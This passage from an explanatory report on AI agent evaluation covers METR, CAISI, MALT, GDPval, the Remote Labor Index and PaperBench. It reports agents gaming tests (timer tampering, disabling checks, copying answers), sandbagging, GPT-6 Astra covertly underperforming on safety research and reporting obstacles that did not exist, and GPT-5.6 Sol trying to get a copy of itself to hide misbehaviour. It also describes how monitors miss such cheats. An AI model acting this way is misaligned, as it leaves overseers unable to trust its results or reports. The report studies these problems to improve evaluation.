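To turn these rates into time horizons, suppose that every task takes a person 16 hours and that b is 1, so that success falls from 80% to 50% to 20% as tasks get four times longer at each step. The three rules then give time horizons of 4, 16 and 64 hours for the same ten transcripts. (A real fit also includes shorter tasks, which steady the curve somewhat.)

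The last column of the table shows what each rule assumes about capability. The six runs in which the agent cheated don't show how it would have done otherwise. Leaving them out isn't neutral, because it assumes that the agent would have done as well on them as it did in its honest runs. This overstates the agent's capability if it cheats mostly when it is stuck, since it would have done worse on those runs. Counting the cheats as failures understates its capability if it cheats whenever that is quicker, including on tasks it could easily do.

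Leaving out runs also shrinks the sample. With two successes in four runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 93%. The excluded runs may also all come from the same few tasks. METR runs each task six times, and an agent that finds a loophole on the first attempt may well find it on the other five.

The strict rule makes sense for someone who wants to hand work to the agent, because a cheated task leaves the work undone. It suits a risk assessment less well, where underestimating the model is the more serious mistake. Publishing all three figures, as METR did, at least shows how much the result depends on the rule. A better solution is to close the loophole and rerun the tasks, which would show how many of the six the agent could do without cheating. Clearer instructions may also help, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how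 often models cheat.

### How evaluators find the cheats

Reading every transcript is rarely practical, because a METR evaluation involves about 1,000 runs and each run can contain many steps. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then check the flagged runs and settle any changes to the scores. The whole evaluation, including setting up the model and repairing broken tasks, typically takes at least one to two weeks.

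The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, built a similar system to search its old transcripts. In late 2025 Hamin and Edelman reported its findings on three benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles, agents looked up answers and walkthroughs online, and at least 0.3% of the transcripts were successes that depended on cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, some agents found newer versions of the code (0.1%) and others switched off the checks inside the tests (0.2%). The highest figure, 4.8%, came from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks agents to exploit a particular known flaw in a piece of software. Agents instead crashed the target server with a generic attack that didn't use the flaw.

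All of these figures are lower bounds, and most are too small to change a benchmark score much. But they are averages over many runs, and the models CAISI evaluated were older than GPT-5.6 Sol, so cheating can still make another model's score meaningless.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes starting with overzealous reviewers that flagged, for example, every internet search or every successful solution that differed from the official one. People then read the flagged transcripts and refined the rubric. Weeding out false alarms is easier than discovering a kind of cheating that no reviewer has flagged. CAISI also had several models review each transcript independently. Disagreements often came from an unclear rule, and combining the models' scores reduced the effect of one model's occasional mistake.

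The reviewers struggled to tell from the transcript alone whether the agent had passed, so CAISI told them. They became much more reliable once they had the intended solution, particularly on security puzzles, where a legitimate route to the answer can look suspicious. Examples of what did and did not count as cheating also helped.

Reviewers can't reliably tell cheating from ingenuity until the evaluators have decided what agents are allowed to do, and sometimes the rules themselves were at fault. CAISI's instructions for CVE-Bench had told agents not to look up any further details of the flaw, but the team thought it reasonable for an agent to download the software's source code, as a human researcher would. It rewrote the instructions to allow this while still forbidding agents to look up analyses of the flaw or code that exploits it. Rewriting rules like this one also reduced false alarms.

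### How many cheats a model catches

To test such reviewers, evaluators need transcripts that people have already labelled. METR (2025) built a dataset called MALT for this purpose. It contains 10,919 transcripts from 21 models on 403 tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts, including 1,014 clean runs, 103 in which a model hacked its reward without being prompted to, and many in which METR had told a model to sandbag (underperform on purpose).

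Each model reviewer, or monitor, read a transcript in pieces and scored it from 0 to 10. The best monitor, GPT-5, scored a randomly chosen reward-hacking run higher than a randomly chosen clean run about 96% of the time. For sandbagging, the figure was 91%.

Evaluators have to choose the monitor score above which people will read a transcript. METR estimated that its staff could cope with false alarms on about 5% of clean runs. At that setting, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Suppose an agent cheats by reward hacking in 50 of 1,000 runs. The monitor would flag about 44 of those runs and 48 clean ones, so people would read about 90 transcripts. They could clear up the false alarms, but they wouldn't see the six or seven cheating runs that the monitor missed. If the agent cheated in 200 runs, the monitor would miss about 26.

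The 87% probably overestimates how much cheating monitors catch in general. METR found its 103 examples by looking for anomalous scores, by searching for keywords, and with some help from model classifiers. Cheating that escaped all of these methods is not in the dataset, so it can't lower the measured rate. With a sample this small, sampling error alone would also allow a true rate from about 79% to 92%. During its evaluation of GPT-5, METR found, by other means, a few obvious cases of reward hacking that its monitors had failed to flag.

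Some of the monitors' mistakes are surprisingly basic. One agent, told to make a program run faster, tampered with the clock that timed it. The monitor, o4-mini, gave the run a score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not interfered with any timers. METR had put little effort into improving its monitors' prompts and expects that better prompts and stronger models would fix many of these failures.

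### How often judges agree with experts

A model judge can also assess, more broadly, whether an agent did its task. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on 1,302 runs by web-browsing agents, whose tasks included using shopping sites, forums and office software. A team of six experts studied the screenshots, actions and reasoning from the runs and labelled each run a success or a failure. A second expert relabelled one group of runs and agreed with the first on 89.3% of them.

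None of the judges reached 70% precision, meaning that experts rejected more than 30% of the runs each judge passed. The benchmarks' own rule-based checkers had higher precision, at 83.8%, but passed only 55.9% of the successful runs. In one task, for example, the agent must name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The checker accepts only the park's name by itself, so it fails an agent that answers in a full sentence naming Acadia National Park.

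The published percentages for WebArena, one of the five benchmarks, are detailed enough to reconstruct the underlying counts. Of 310 runs, the experts passed 119 and failed 191.

| Grader | Runs passed | False passes (of 191 failures) | False fails (of 119 successes) | Agreement with experts | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge using GPT-4o | 151 | 45 (24%) | 13 (11%) | 81% | 0.62 |
| WebArena's own checkers | 81 | 17 (9%) | 55 (46%) | 77% | 0.48 |

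The judge has the higher kappa but accepts more than twice as many bad runs as the checkers. It would be the better choice for estimating an agent's success rate, which was 49% according to the judge, 26% according to the checkers and 38% according to the experts. It looks worse as a source of reward, because it would reward almost a quarter of the failed runs. Neither grader ranks the agents correctly. The experts passed 42% of the runs by an agent using GPT-4o and 33% of those by one using Qwen2.5-VL, but both the judge and the checkers put the Qwen agent ahead.

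The two graders err in opposite directions, but combining them won't correct both kinds of error if the reviewer reads only passes, as one searching for successful cheats does. Such a reviewer can remove false passes but can't restore runs that the tests wrongly failed. On WebArena, the 55 rejected successes would stay rejected however good the reviewer was. This kind of review can therefore only lower scores, and correcting false fails requires someone to read the failed runs too.

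The judges often missed details of the task. In one run, a user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right cereal in the basket and stopped without buying it, but the judge recorded a purchase. Lù and colleagues also found that an agent's account of its work could mislead a judge into passing a failed run.

These judges used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and stronger models would presumably do better. MALT's results with GPT-5 are more encouraging, but the two studies are not directly comparable. METR used its monitors to separate clean runs from runs with a known kind of bad behaviour, while a judge on a web task has to check every detail of the user's request.

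### Cheating that nobody detects

Any cheat that reviewers miss counts as a success. In the ten-run example, a monitor that caught 87% of cheats would miss, on average, about 0.8 of the six. The strict rule would then give a success rate of about 28% instead of 20%, and a time horizon of just over 6 hours instead of 4. Its result is a cautious estimate of what a model can do honestly only if reviewers catch nearly every cheat, though it is often taken as one.

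A fall in detected cheating is also ambiguous. METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also have exposed more serious problems. METR says it could become more worried if a later model showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to evade detection. The incidents OpenAI shared already included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR thinks a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot settle whether a model is evading detection, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

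### Low effort that looks like inability

Reviewers who look for cheating concentrate on suspicious successes. But an agent can also distort a measurement by failing a task it could have done, and its transcript may look the same as if the task had been too hard for it. In one MALT transcript, an agent gave up with about half of its token budget left, on a task that other models and people had completed. METR labels such runs but warns that the behaviour can have innocent explanations.

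MALT's 78% catch rate for sandbagging is weak evidence of how well monitors catch subtle cases. METR found no severe examples that arose naturally, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce them and had another model edit out references to the instructions. Many of the resulting examples are obvious, yet the monitors still did noticeably worse on sandbagging when they could not see the agent's reasoning. Hiding the reasoning made little difference for reward hacking. An agent that quietly stops trying may not leave evidence in the code or commands, as a cheating agent generally does.

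OpenAI reported a natural case in November 2026. Its researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps to safety research tasks, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misaligned. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's post at length.

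OpenAI tested the suspicion with pairs of coding tasks. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, says the code in each pair was technically the same. Only the names, comments and documentation differed, presenting one task as safety research and the other as research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden rubric under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. The earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

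OpenAI then removed different groups of runs to see which of them accounted for the gap.

| Runs included | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All runs | 6 |
| Without explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning showed a decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs whose reasoning expressed any ethical doubt | 0.75 |

Searching the reasoning for a stated decision to hold back would therefore have explained very little of the shortfall. Ethical doubt is a much better marker, but that doesn't prove the doubt caused the drop, because OpenAI removed individual runs and the tasks left on each side may no longer match. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research, and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. Instructions to be careful widened the gap by half, which fits that explanation.

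An evaluator who had seen only the safety tasks would have concluded that Astra could complete about 10% of them, and reading each transcript carefully might not have changed that conclusion. OpenAI could measure the shortfall because it had matched tasks to compare. METR had made the same point about MALT, noting that detecting sandbagging may require comparing an agent's performance across different tasks.

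The gap was close to zero when Astra's reinforcement learning began and grew during training. In certain tests, one of the training graders scored covertly withholding help higher than openly refusing or doing the whole task, according to IT之家. OpenAI could not establish whether that grader had caused the behaviour.

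## Professionals judging finished work: GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Transcript reviewers correct an automatic score, but much office work can't be scored automatically, because no program can tell whether a sales presentation or a set of architectural drawings is good enough to use. Two benchmarks from October 2025 rely on people to judge the finished work. In OpenAI's GDPval, professionals compare a model's work with a human professional's without knowing which is which. In the Remote Labor Index (RLI), built by the research non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, evaluators decide whether a client would accept what an agent delivers.

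### Comparing a model's work with a professional's

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) draws its tasks from the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, it covers the occupations that have the highest total wages and consist mainly of digital work. This gives 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and industrial engineers.

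Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own past work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and the work the professional produced. At least three people reviewed every task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and OpenAI published 220 of them and used those for its main results. The 220 tasks take a professional about seven hours each on average.

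*GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a leaderboard run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, includes a task from the work of a touring band's sound technician. The technician has to draw a one-page stage plan for each venue, with icons for the amplifiers, microphones and monitors and numbered lists of inputs and outputs. A program could check the numbering, but not whether a stage crew could work from the plan.

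Experts in the task's occupation grade it by reading the request and reference files, then ranking two or more unlabelled deliverables and explaining their choice. The blinding is imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally identified itself by name.

OpenAI ran each model three times on each task and had three experts grade each result, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model takes roughly a year of full-time expert work.

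Review takes long enough to cancel much of the time a user might save. Suppose a professional lets a model try a task once, checks the result, and does the whole job by hand if it isn't good enough. Then

expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − w) × human's time,

where w is the chance that the model's work is good enough. Experts took 109 minutes on average the first time they graded a task, and the job itself took 404 minutes. The model needs only a few minutes, so it saves time overall only if w is above about 27%. Patwardhan and colleagues used each model's win rate as w. With GPT-5 (39%), the work went 1.12 times as fast as without a model. With GPT-4o (12.5%), it went more slowly.

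### What the score means

GDPval's headline score is the share of comparisons in which experts rated the model's work as good as or better than the professional's. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest, at 47.6%. A score of 50% doesn't mean parity, because ties count as much as wins. If two equally good professionals each won 40% of their comparisons and tied the other 20%, each would score 60%.

A loss also doesn't mean that the work was useless. OpenAI asked other experts to review the deliverables with which GPT-5 had lost. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic (about 3% as catastrophic), 23% as better than the human's work, and nearly half as usable but weaker than the human's.

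### What 71% agreement can show

Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. They counted two verdicts as full agreement if they matched, half agreement if only one was a tie, and no agreement if one favoured the model and the other the human. By this measure, the grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

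The five-point gap is larger than it looks because two graders who gave random verdicts in the same proportions would agree at least 50% of the time. The experts exceeded that 50% by 20.8 points and the automated grader by 15.7, or about a quarter less.

It's harder to say how good the grader is in absolute terms, because that depends on why the experts disagree. Here are two simple explanations, both of which ignore ties.

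| Why experts agree only 71% of the time | Highest agreement a perfect grader could reach | What the automated grader's 66% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Every comparison has a right answer, and each expert misses it 18% of the time | 82% | It misses the right answer 26% of the time |
| 42% of comparisons are clear-cut, and the rest are toss-ups | 71% | It gets about 12% of the clear-cut ones wrong |

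In the first case, two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong. If c is the chance that an expert is right, then c² + (1 − c)² = 0.708, which gives c = 0.82. A grader that was always right would disagree with an expert only when the expert was wrong, so it would agree with the expert 82% of the time. In the second case, nobody can do better than chance on the toss-ups, so a perfect grader would agree with an expert no more often than another expert does.

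The agreement rate therefore can't show whether the grader is clearly worse than an expert or fairly close to one. Using three experts per deliverable doesn't help either, because all three would agree 56% of the time under either explanation. Telling the two explanations apart would take a larger panel.

If the first explanation is right, experts' random mistakes also push every model's headline score towards 50%. A model whose work was really better in 30% of comparisons would appear to win about 37%. Some of the apparent closeness between models and professionals could come from these mistakes.

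### A grader judging its own family

The automated grader agreed less with the experts on work from OpenAI's own stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to earlier evidence that language models often favour their own answers. Capability could explain some of the lower agreement, because the grader agreed less with the experts on stronger models in general, whose work is harder to tell from a professional's. But capability is probably not the whole explanation, because the grader came closest to the level at which experts agreed with each other when it judged work from other companies' models.

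Still, a low agreement rate doesn't show whether the grader rated OpenAI's work too high or too low. Showing favouritism would require comparing the grader's win rates with the experts' for each company's models. OpenAI offers the grader as a cheaper proxy for expert comparison, which it still recommends. It also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks, such as those that require internet access, because the grader couldn't assess them reliably.

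### Would a client accept it?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) collects 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on Upwork, in fields including animation, product design, architecture and game development. Each project has a brief, input files and the professional's deliverable. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few long ones raise the average time to 28.9 hours.

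The researchers first tried itemised rubrics, but work could satisfy the items and still fall short of professional standards, so they switched to one overall judgement. Evaluators take the position of a reasonable client and compare the agent's files with the professional's. They choose one of three verdicts: the agent's work is worse and the client would reject it, it is as good and the client would accept it, or it is better. The last two count as success, and the majority of three evaluators decides. If the professional's work has small flaws, evaluators must forgive similar ones in the agent's.

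Unlike GDPval's graders, the Remote Labor Index's evaluators know which deliverable is the professional's, and their training covers the typical faults of AI work. This probably helps them spot real problems, but it could also make them expect failure.

In the first results, the agent Manus scored highest at 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. The other agents scored between 0.8% and 2.1%. Many failures were obvious. Evaluators found corrupted files in 17.6% of deliverables and incomplete work in 35.7%, including eight-second videos when the brief asked for eight minutes.

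Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every success by hand, along with comparisons from 50 randomly chosen projects. They found no wrongly rejected work among the 50, but with a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as 5.8%. If evaluators had wrongly rejected that share of the failures, the best agent's true score would have been about 8%.

GPT-5 scored 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), compared with a 39% win rate on GDPval. The projects are a more likely reason for the gap than the question graders were asked. RLI's projects are longer and involve far more design, video and 3D modelling, and the researchers left out content writing because AI could already do many of those jobs. The grading question can't explain much of the gap. Experts thought nearly half of GPT-5's losing work on GDPval was usable, so asking whether a client would accept the work, as RLI does,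 might well have raised its score there.

### Why RLI's evaluators agreed so often

RLI's evaluators agreed on 94.4% of accept-or-reject verdicts, far more than GDPval's experts. The higher agreement doesn't show that they were better judges, since two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues don't report how often individual evaluators passed a project, so readers can't calculate kappa, which corrects for chance agreement.

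In a second, more direct test, RLI evaluators compared two AI deliverables for the same project and said which was closer to acceptable, or that they were equally close. Agreement fell to 56.9%, compared with about 33% for random choice among the three options. Evaluators picked opposite winners 5.9% of the time. In the other 37.2% of cases, one evaluator called a tie and the other picked a winner. GDPval's formula gives half credit for those cases, which makes the agreement rate 56.9 + 18.6, or 75.5%.

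That is close to the 70.8% for GDPval's experts, so on the same projects, RLI's evaluators lost most of their lead in agreement when they had to choose between two similar pieces of work. GDPval shows the same pattern, since its experts agreed most about the weakest models.

Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work improved, and suggested countering this with more experienced evaluators and more time. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the benchmark's leaderboard page, still listed 94.4% agreement after much stronger models had joined. A new measurement would be more informative than the old one, because two evaluators who each passed 21% of projects at random would agree only about 67% of the time. At that pass rate, agreement near 94% would be impressive.

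### Who graded the 2026 scores

The best RLI score has risen about eightfold in a year. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In October, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, a difference of one project. With 240 projects, the leader's true rate could be from about 17% to 27% based on sampling error alone.

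Better set-ups account for part of the rise. In the mid-2026 runs, agents had up to 24 hours and a budget of $50 to $150 per project, compared with a cap of $30 in 2025. A second agent also criticised each draft before the first agent submitted it.

"GDPval score" can mean two different things, and only one of them involves human graders.

| Published score | Who judges | What they compare the model's work with | Leader |
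|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, in OpenAI's 2025 paper | Professionals in the same occupation | A professional's work | Claude Opus 4.1, 47.6% wins or ties |
| GDPval-AA v2.1, November 2026 | Language models | Other models' work | Claude Opus 5.5, rating of 1866 |
| RLI, October 2026 | Trained human evaluators | A professional's work | Claude Opus 5.5, 21.25% accepted |

GDPval-AA uses OpenAI's 220 public tasks but has a model judge the work instead of human graders. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company gives the judge a task and two models' submissions, with the models' names hidden. It converts the verdicts into Elo ratings, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600. A rating of 1866, for example, shows how a model compares with other models, but not whether its work is as good as a professional's.

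*Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* reports that the first version had a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro. Version 2.1 has three: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Only one of them decides each comparison, and any task with audio or video goes to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Using several judges dilutes a preference for their own families without removing it. Suppose that Claude Opus 5 gave Claude models a 62% chance of beating equally good opponents, and that the other two judges were fair. Claude models would then win 54% of such comparisons, which is worth about 28 Elo points. Opus 5.5 leads Meta's Muse Wonder Full by 9 points and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro by 10, and neither of those companies has a model among the judges. (The margins of error are about 26 points in any case.)

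The 62% is a made-up figure, and the real bias may be much smaller. Artificial Analysis looked for self-preference on a separate legal benchmark with a similar panel and found very little. But those judges marked work against fixed criteria, which leaves less room for preference than choosing the better of two submissions.

### A judge calibrated on weaker models

The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing RLI's human evaluators with an agent that opens both deliverables, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers tuned the agent's threshold so that its overall pass rate on four earlier models matched the human evaluators' figure of 3.3%, then ran it on two newer models.

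| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge | False passes, at minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 projects) | 17.9% (43) | 28 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 projects) | 18.8% (45) | 25 of 45 |

The last column assumes that the judge graded all 240 projects and passed every deliverable that people had accepted. Even then, more than half of its passes were wrong. The judge had matched the human pass rate on weak models because both it and people rejected nearly everything, so the match gave little evidence of how it would grade work that was nearly good enough.

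The judge ranked the models in almost the same order as people did (a rank correlation of 0.90). This gives some support to GDPval-AA, which needs only the order. It doesn't support rankings among closely matched models, such as the top three, and a model judge's pass rate shouldn't replace a human one.

### Does polish sway the graders?

Claude Opus 4.1 ranked first on GDPval partly because its documents and slides looked good, while GPT-5 was more accurate. GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting. When OpenAI prompted it to convert its files to images and check them before submitting, its win rate rose by five percentage points. The same prompt also told it to check that it had followed the instructions, so better formatting may not explain the whole gain.

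Presentation clearly affects the scores, but that isn't necessarily a mistake. A manager would send back a slide deck with text running off the page. The score becomes misleading when someone reads it as a measure of reasoning or accuracy. Artificial Analysis deals with this in another benchmark, AA-Briefcase, by asking its judges separately which submission has the better analysis and which looks more professional. It then combines the answers with a rubric score into one headline rating, so readers have to check the separate scores to distinguish analysis from presentation.

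Polish is a more serious problem when it hides missing work. One RLI client wanted a floor plan and photorealistic images of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator instead of rendering it from the 3D model, which was crude and untextured. Anyone who opens the 3D model can see this. The Center for AI Safety thinks its automated judge fails largely because it can't reliably operate the software needed to inspect such files.

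Human evaluators can also miss such things if they hurry. In 2025, RLI evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each project, though the projects had taken professionals days, and they could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. That was reasonable when the flaws were obvious, but work that looks finished needs a longer inspection, and Mazeika and colleagues expected the time per project to rise.

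### No chance to ask

In both benchmarks, as in METR's maintainer study, the agent gets one attempt and no feedback, which can make it look worse than it would be in practice. It also can't ask what the client meant, and a small misreading of the brief can make the whole project fail.

The format can also make an agent look better, since someone else has already worked out what needs doing. OpenAI tested this by shortening GDPval's requests to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter versions left out details such as where to find particular data or how to format the result. Experts rated GPT-5's work lower, and the model struggled to work out the missing context. (OpenAI used an earlier version of the task set, so the size of the drop isn't comparable with the main results.)

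Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* seems only partly right in arguing that RLI is more realistic in this respect because freelance briefs are underspecified. Mazeika and colleagues went back to freelancers for clarifications and missing materials when a project needed them, and excluded work that requires talking to the client. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, consider the tasks in both benchmarks well-defined and fairly self-contained. They expect progress on the benchmarks to track real usefulness, but say high scores wouldn't imply the end-to-end automation of digital professions.

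Scale Labs has a separate benchmark, HiL-Bench, that tests whether agents notice gaps in their information and ask targeted questions. In October, Meta's Muse Wonder 1.0 led with 79.7, while GPT-6 Astra, one project behind the leader on RLI, scored 65.3.

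## A model judge with an unseen rubric: PaperBench

PaperBench, an OpenAI benchmark from April 2025, tests whether agents can reproduce machine-learning papers. It relies on itemised rubrics, which the Remote Labor Index team gave up on. An expert can need tens of hours to grade a single attempt, and most attempts succeed only in part. OpenAI therefore broke each paper into many small pass-or-fail criteria, which the agent never sees, and had a model judge check them one by one.

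*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The agent gets a paper and a file of clarifications from the paper's authors, and must write all the code from scratch. It may browse the web but may not look at the authors' code. Its submission must include a script, `reproduce.sh`, that runs the experiments. The evaluators then copy the submission to a clean machine and run the script there, which helps them distinguish results the code produced from results the agent typed in.

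### A tree of weighted criteria

Two research engineers drafted each rubric, and one of the paper's original authors checked it. Each rubric is a tree whose root is the requirement that the submission reproduces the paper. The branches cover particular methods and experiments. The researchers kept dividing the branches until an expert who knew the paper could check each requirement in under 15 minutes. The rubrics have 8,316 of these smallest requirements, called leaves, ranging from 69 for one paper to 1,963 for another.

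A code leaf is graded on whether the submission correctly implements a requirement, an execution leaf on whether the script ran that code, and a result leaf on whether the outcome agrees with the paper. Replication means matching the paper's results, so the code and execution leaves are included to give partial credit.

Each leaf scores 0 or 1. Every other node scores the weighted mean of its children:

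score(node) = Σ (weight of child × score of child) / Σ (weight of child).

The weights reflect how important each child is compared with its siblings, not how hard it is. Here is a small invented example.

| Branch (weight) | Leaf (weight) | Grade | Branch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method implemented (2) | Model architecture (1) | 1 | |
| | Data preparation (1) | 1 | |
| | The paper's new loss function (2) | 0 | (1 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 0.50 |
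| Experiments run (1) | Main training run finishes (3) | 1 | |
| | Comparison run finishes (1) | 0 | (3 + 0) / 4 = 0.75 |
| Results match (1) | Accuracy follows the paper's trend (1) | 0 | 0 |

The root's score is (2 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.75 + 1 × 0) / 4, or about 44%. The missing loss function alone lowers the score by 25 percentage points, because it has half the weight of a branch that has half the weight of the tree.

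A replication that scores 44% may still be useless. This one leaves out the paper's main idea and matches none of its results. Under FrontierCode's rules, one failed blocker would have reduced its score to zero. In OpenAI's main test, the best agent, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 21.0%. That figure is its average score across the papers, not the share of papers it replicated.

### How the judge grades a leaf

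The judge in the main results is OpenAI's o3-mini, and it grades each leaf separately. It first receives the paper, the authors' clarifications (some of which only the judge sees), the criterion, and some of the preceding criteria for context. Then it receives files from the submission. If the files don't all fit in its context window, it ranks them by relevance to the criterion and reads at most the top ten.

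The judge gets different files for each kind of leaf. For a code leaf, it gets the source code, the documentation and the script. For an execution leaf, it also gets the log of the clean run. For a result leaf, it gets the documentation, the script, the log and any files that the run created or changed, but not the source code.

The judge describes what a correct solution should look like, compares the files with that description, and gives a 0 or a 1 with its reasons. Its instructions are to be strict and to treat anything missing as a failure. Another model, GPT-4o, then extracts the grade from the written answer.

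The judge rereads the paper and the files for every leaf, so it uses about 50 million input tokens per submission, or roughly 120,000 per leaf. Grading one submission this way cost $66 in 2025. Starace and colleagues estimate that human grading takes 12 hours per submission, which would cost $1,200 at their assumed rate of $100 an hour. Grading all 646 runs behind their results would cost about $43,000 with the judge and about $775,000 with human graders.

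These figures exclude the work of writing the rubrics. Each rubric took many tens of hours of labour over several weeks, and OpenAI had to approach 42 authors to find 20 who would help. A team grading only one or two attempts per paper might do better to pay an expert to grade them than to write a rubric.

### How closely the judge matched human graders

To test the judge, OpenAI built a second benchmark, JudgeEval. It consists of partial replications of five papers, some made from scratch and some by altering the original authors' code. People graded every leaf, and the researchers compared the judge's grades with the human grades.

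They report an F1 score, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of the leaves passed by the judge that people also passed. Recall is the share of the leaves passed by people that the judge also passed. F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The judge scored 0.83, averaged over the papers, while random grades scored 0.49. The larger model o1 reached 0.84 but cost $830 per paper.

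Like kappa, F1 doesn't show whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. Suppose that 40 of 100 equally weighted leaves deserve to pass. A judge that wrongly passes 7 leaves and wrongly fails 7 has an F1 of about 0.83 and gives the submission the correct score of 40%. A judge that wrongly passes 17 and wrongly fails none has almost the same F1 but gives the submission 57%. OpenAI's judge had an average precision and recall of 0.83 each, which fits the first case, though averages can hide papers on which the judge was too lenient or too strict.

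The judge did worst on the leaves that mattered most to the agents' scores.

| Kind of leaf | Judge's F1 | F1 of random grades | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on these leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.72 | 0.45 | 35.4% |
| Execution | 0.82 | 0.48 | 1.8% |
| Result | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.7% |

Nearly all of Claude's credit came from code that looked right to the judge but either didn't run or didn't produce the paper's results. The overall F1 of 0.83 therefore makes the 21.0% look more reliable than it is. The scores should become more trustworthy as agents earn more credit on the execution and results leaves. But those leaves were also hard for researchers who had or were working toward machine-learning PhDs. On three of the papers, the best of their three attempts earned 72.4% on code, 20.4% on execution and 8.9% on results.

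JudgeEval has two other weaknesses. OpenAI treated the human grades as perfect and didn't report how well human graders agreed with each other, so we don't know how far 0.83 falls short of what a second expert would score. JudgeEval also has no submissions designed to fool the judge.

### What the agent can still work out

OpenAI withheld the rubrics so that agents couldn't tailor their work to the criteria. An agent that had the rubric could write a fragment of code for each criterion and ignore everything else. Without the rubric, it has to work out which parts of the paper matter, which is a large part of the skill being measured. Its score is therefore better evidence of how well it would meet unwritten requirements.

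An agent can still guess some of what the rubric contains. PaperBench tells the agent that it will get partial credit weighted by importance, that experiments found only in an appendix don't count, and that results need only follow the paper's general trends. The instructions also include a toy example with one check each for code, execution and result. An agent that provided all three for each experiment it found in the main text would cover much of the rubric. This does little harm, because honestly trying to meet the likely criteria is mostly the same as doing the task.

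An agent could still exploit weaknesses in the judge without seeing the rubric. Its program could write the paper's published numbers into a results file. When grading a result leaf, the judge would see this file because it is new, but not the source code that shows the numbers were copied. The submission should still fail the code leaves. The judge also reads the agent's own documentation for every leaf, and Lù and colleagues found that web agents' accounts of their own work can mislead a judge. Starace and colleagues say they can't rule out loopholes, and recommend testing judges with adversarial submissions.

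Hiding the rubric also becomes less effective over time. As with hidden tests, a policy rewarded by the rubric can learn the criteria from its scores. OpenAI released the benchmark publicly, so later models may have been exposed to the rubrics.

An agent can also deal with unknown criteria by writing more, which may help it meet some of them. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents from Google, OpenAI and Perplexity that search the web and write reports. People spent over 2,800 hours on the benchmark's 101 requests and 2,593 criteria. For the Google and OpenAI agents, longer reports tended to score higher (a correlation of roughly 0.24 to 0.28). The study can't separate the effect of padding from the possibility that longer reports contain more useful information. Some of its criteria deduct points for errors or irrelevant material, which should make padding less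 effective.

Many of these criteria cover things that the request doesn't mention but a well-informed reader would expect, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. The agents were poor at anticipating them. Missing unstated requirements and failing to combine information from several sources made up 45–50% of all failures, and the best agent scored only 67.7%. Some of those failures may reflect the rubric writers' taste, since they had strong technical backgrounds but weren't necessarily specialists in the subject of each request.

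### Newer judges, and where they fail

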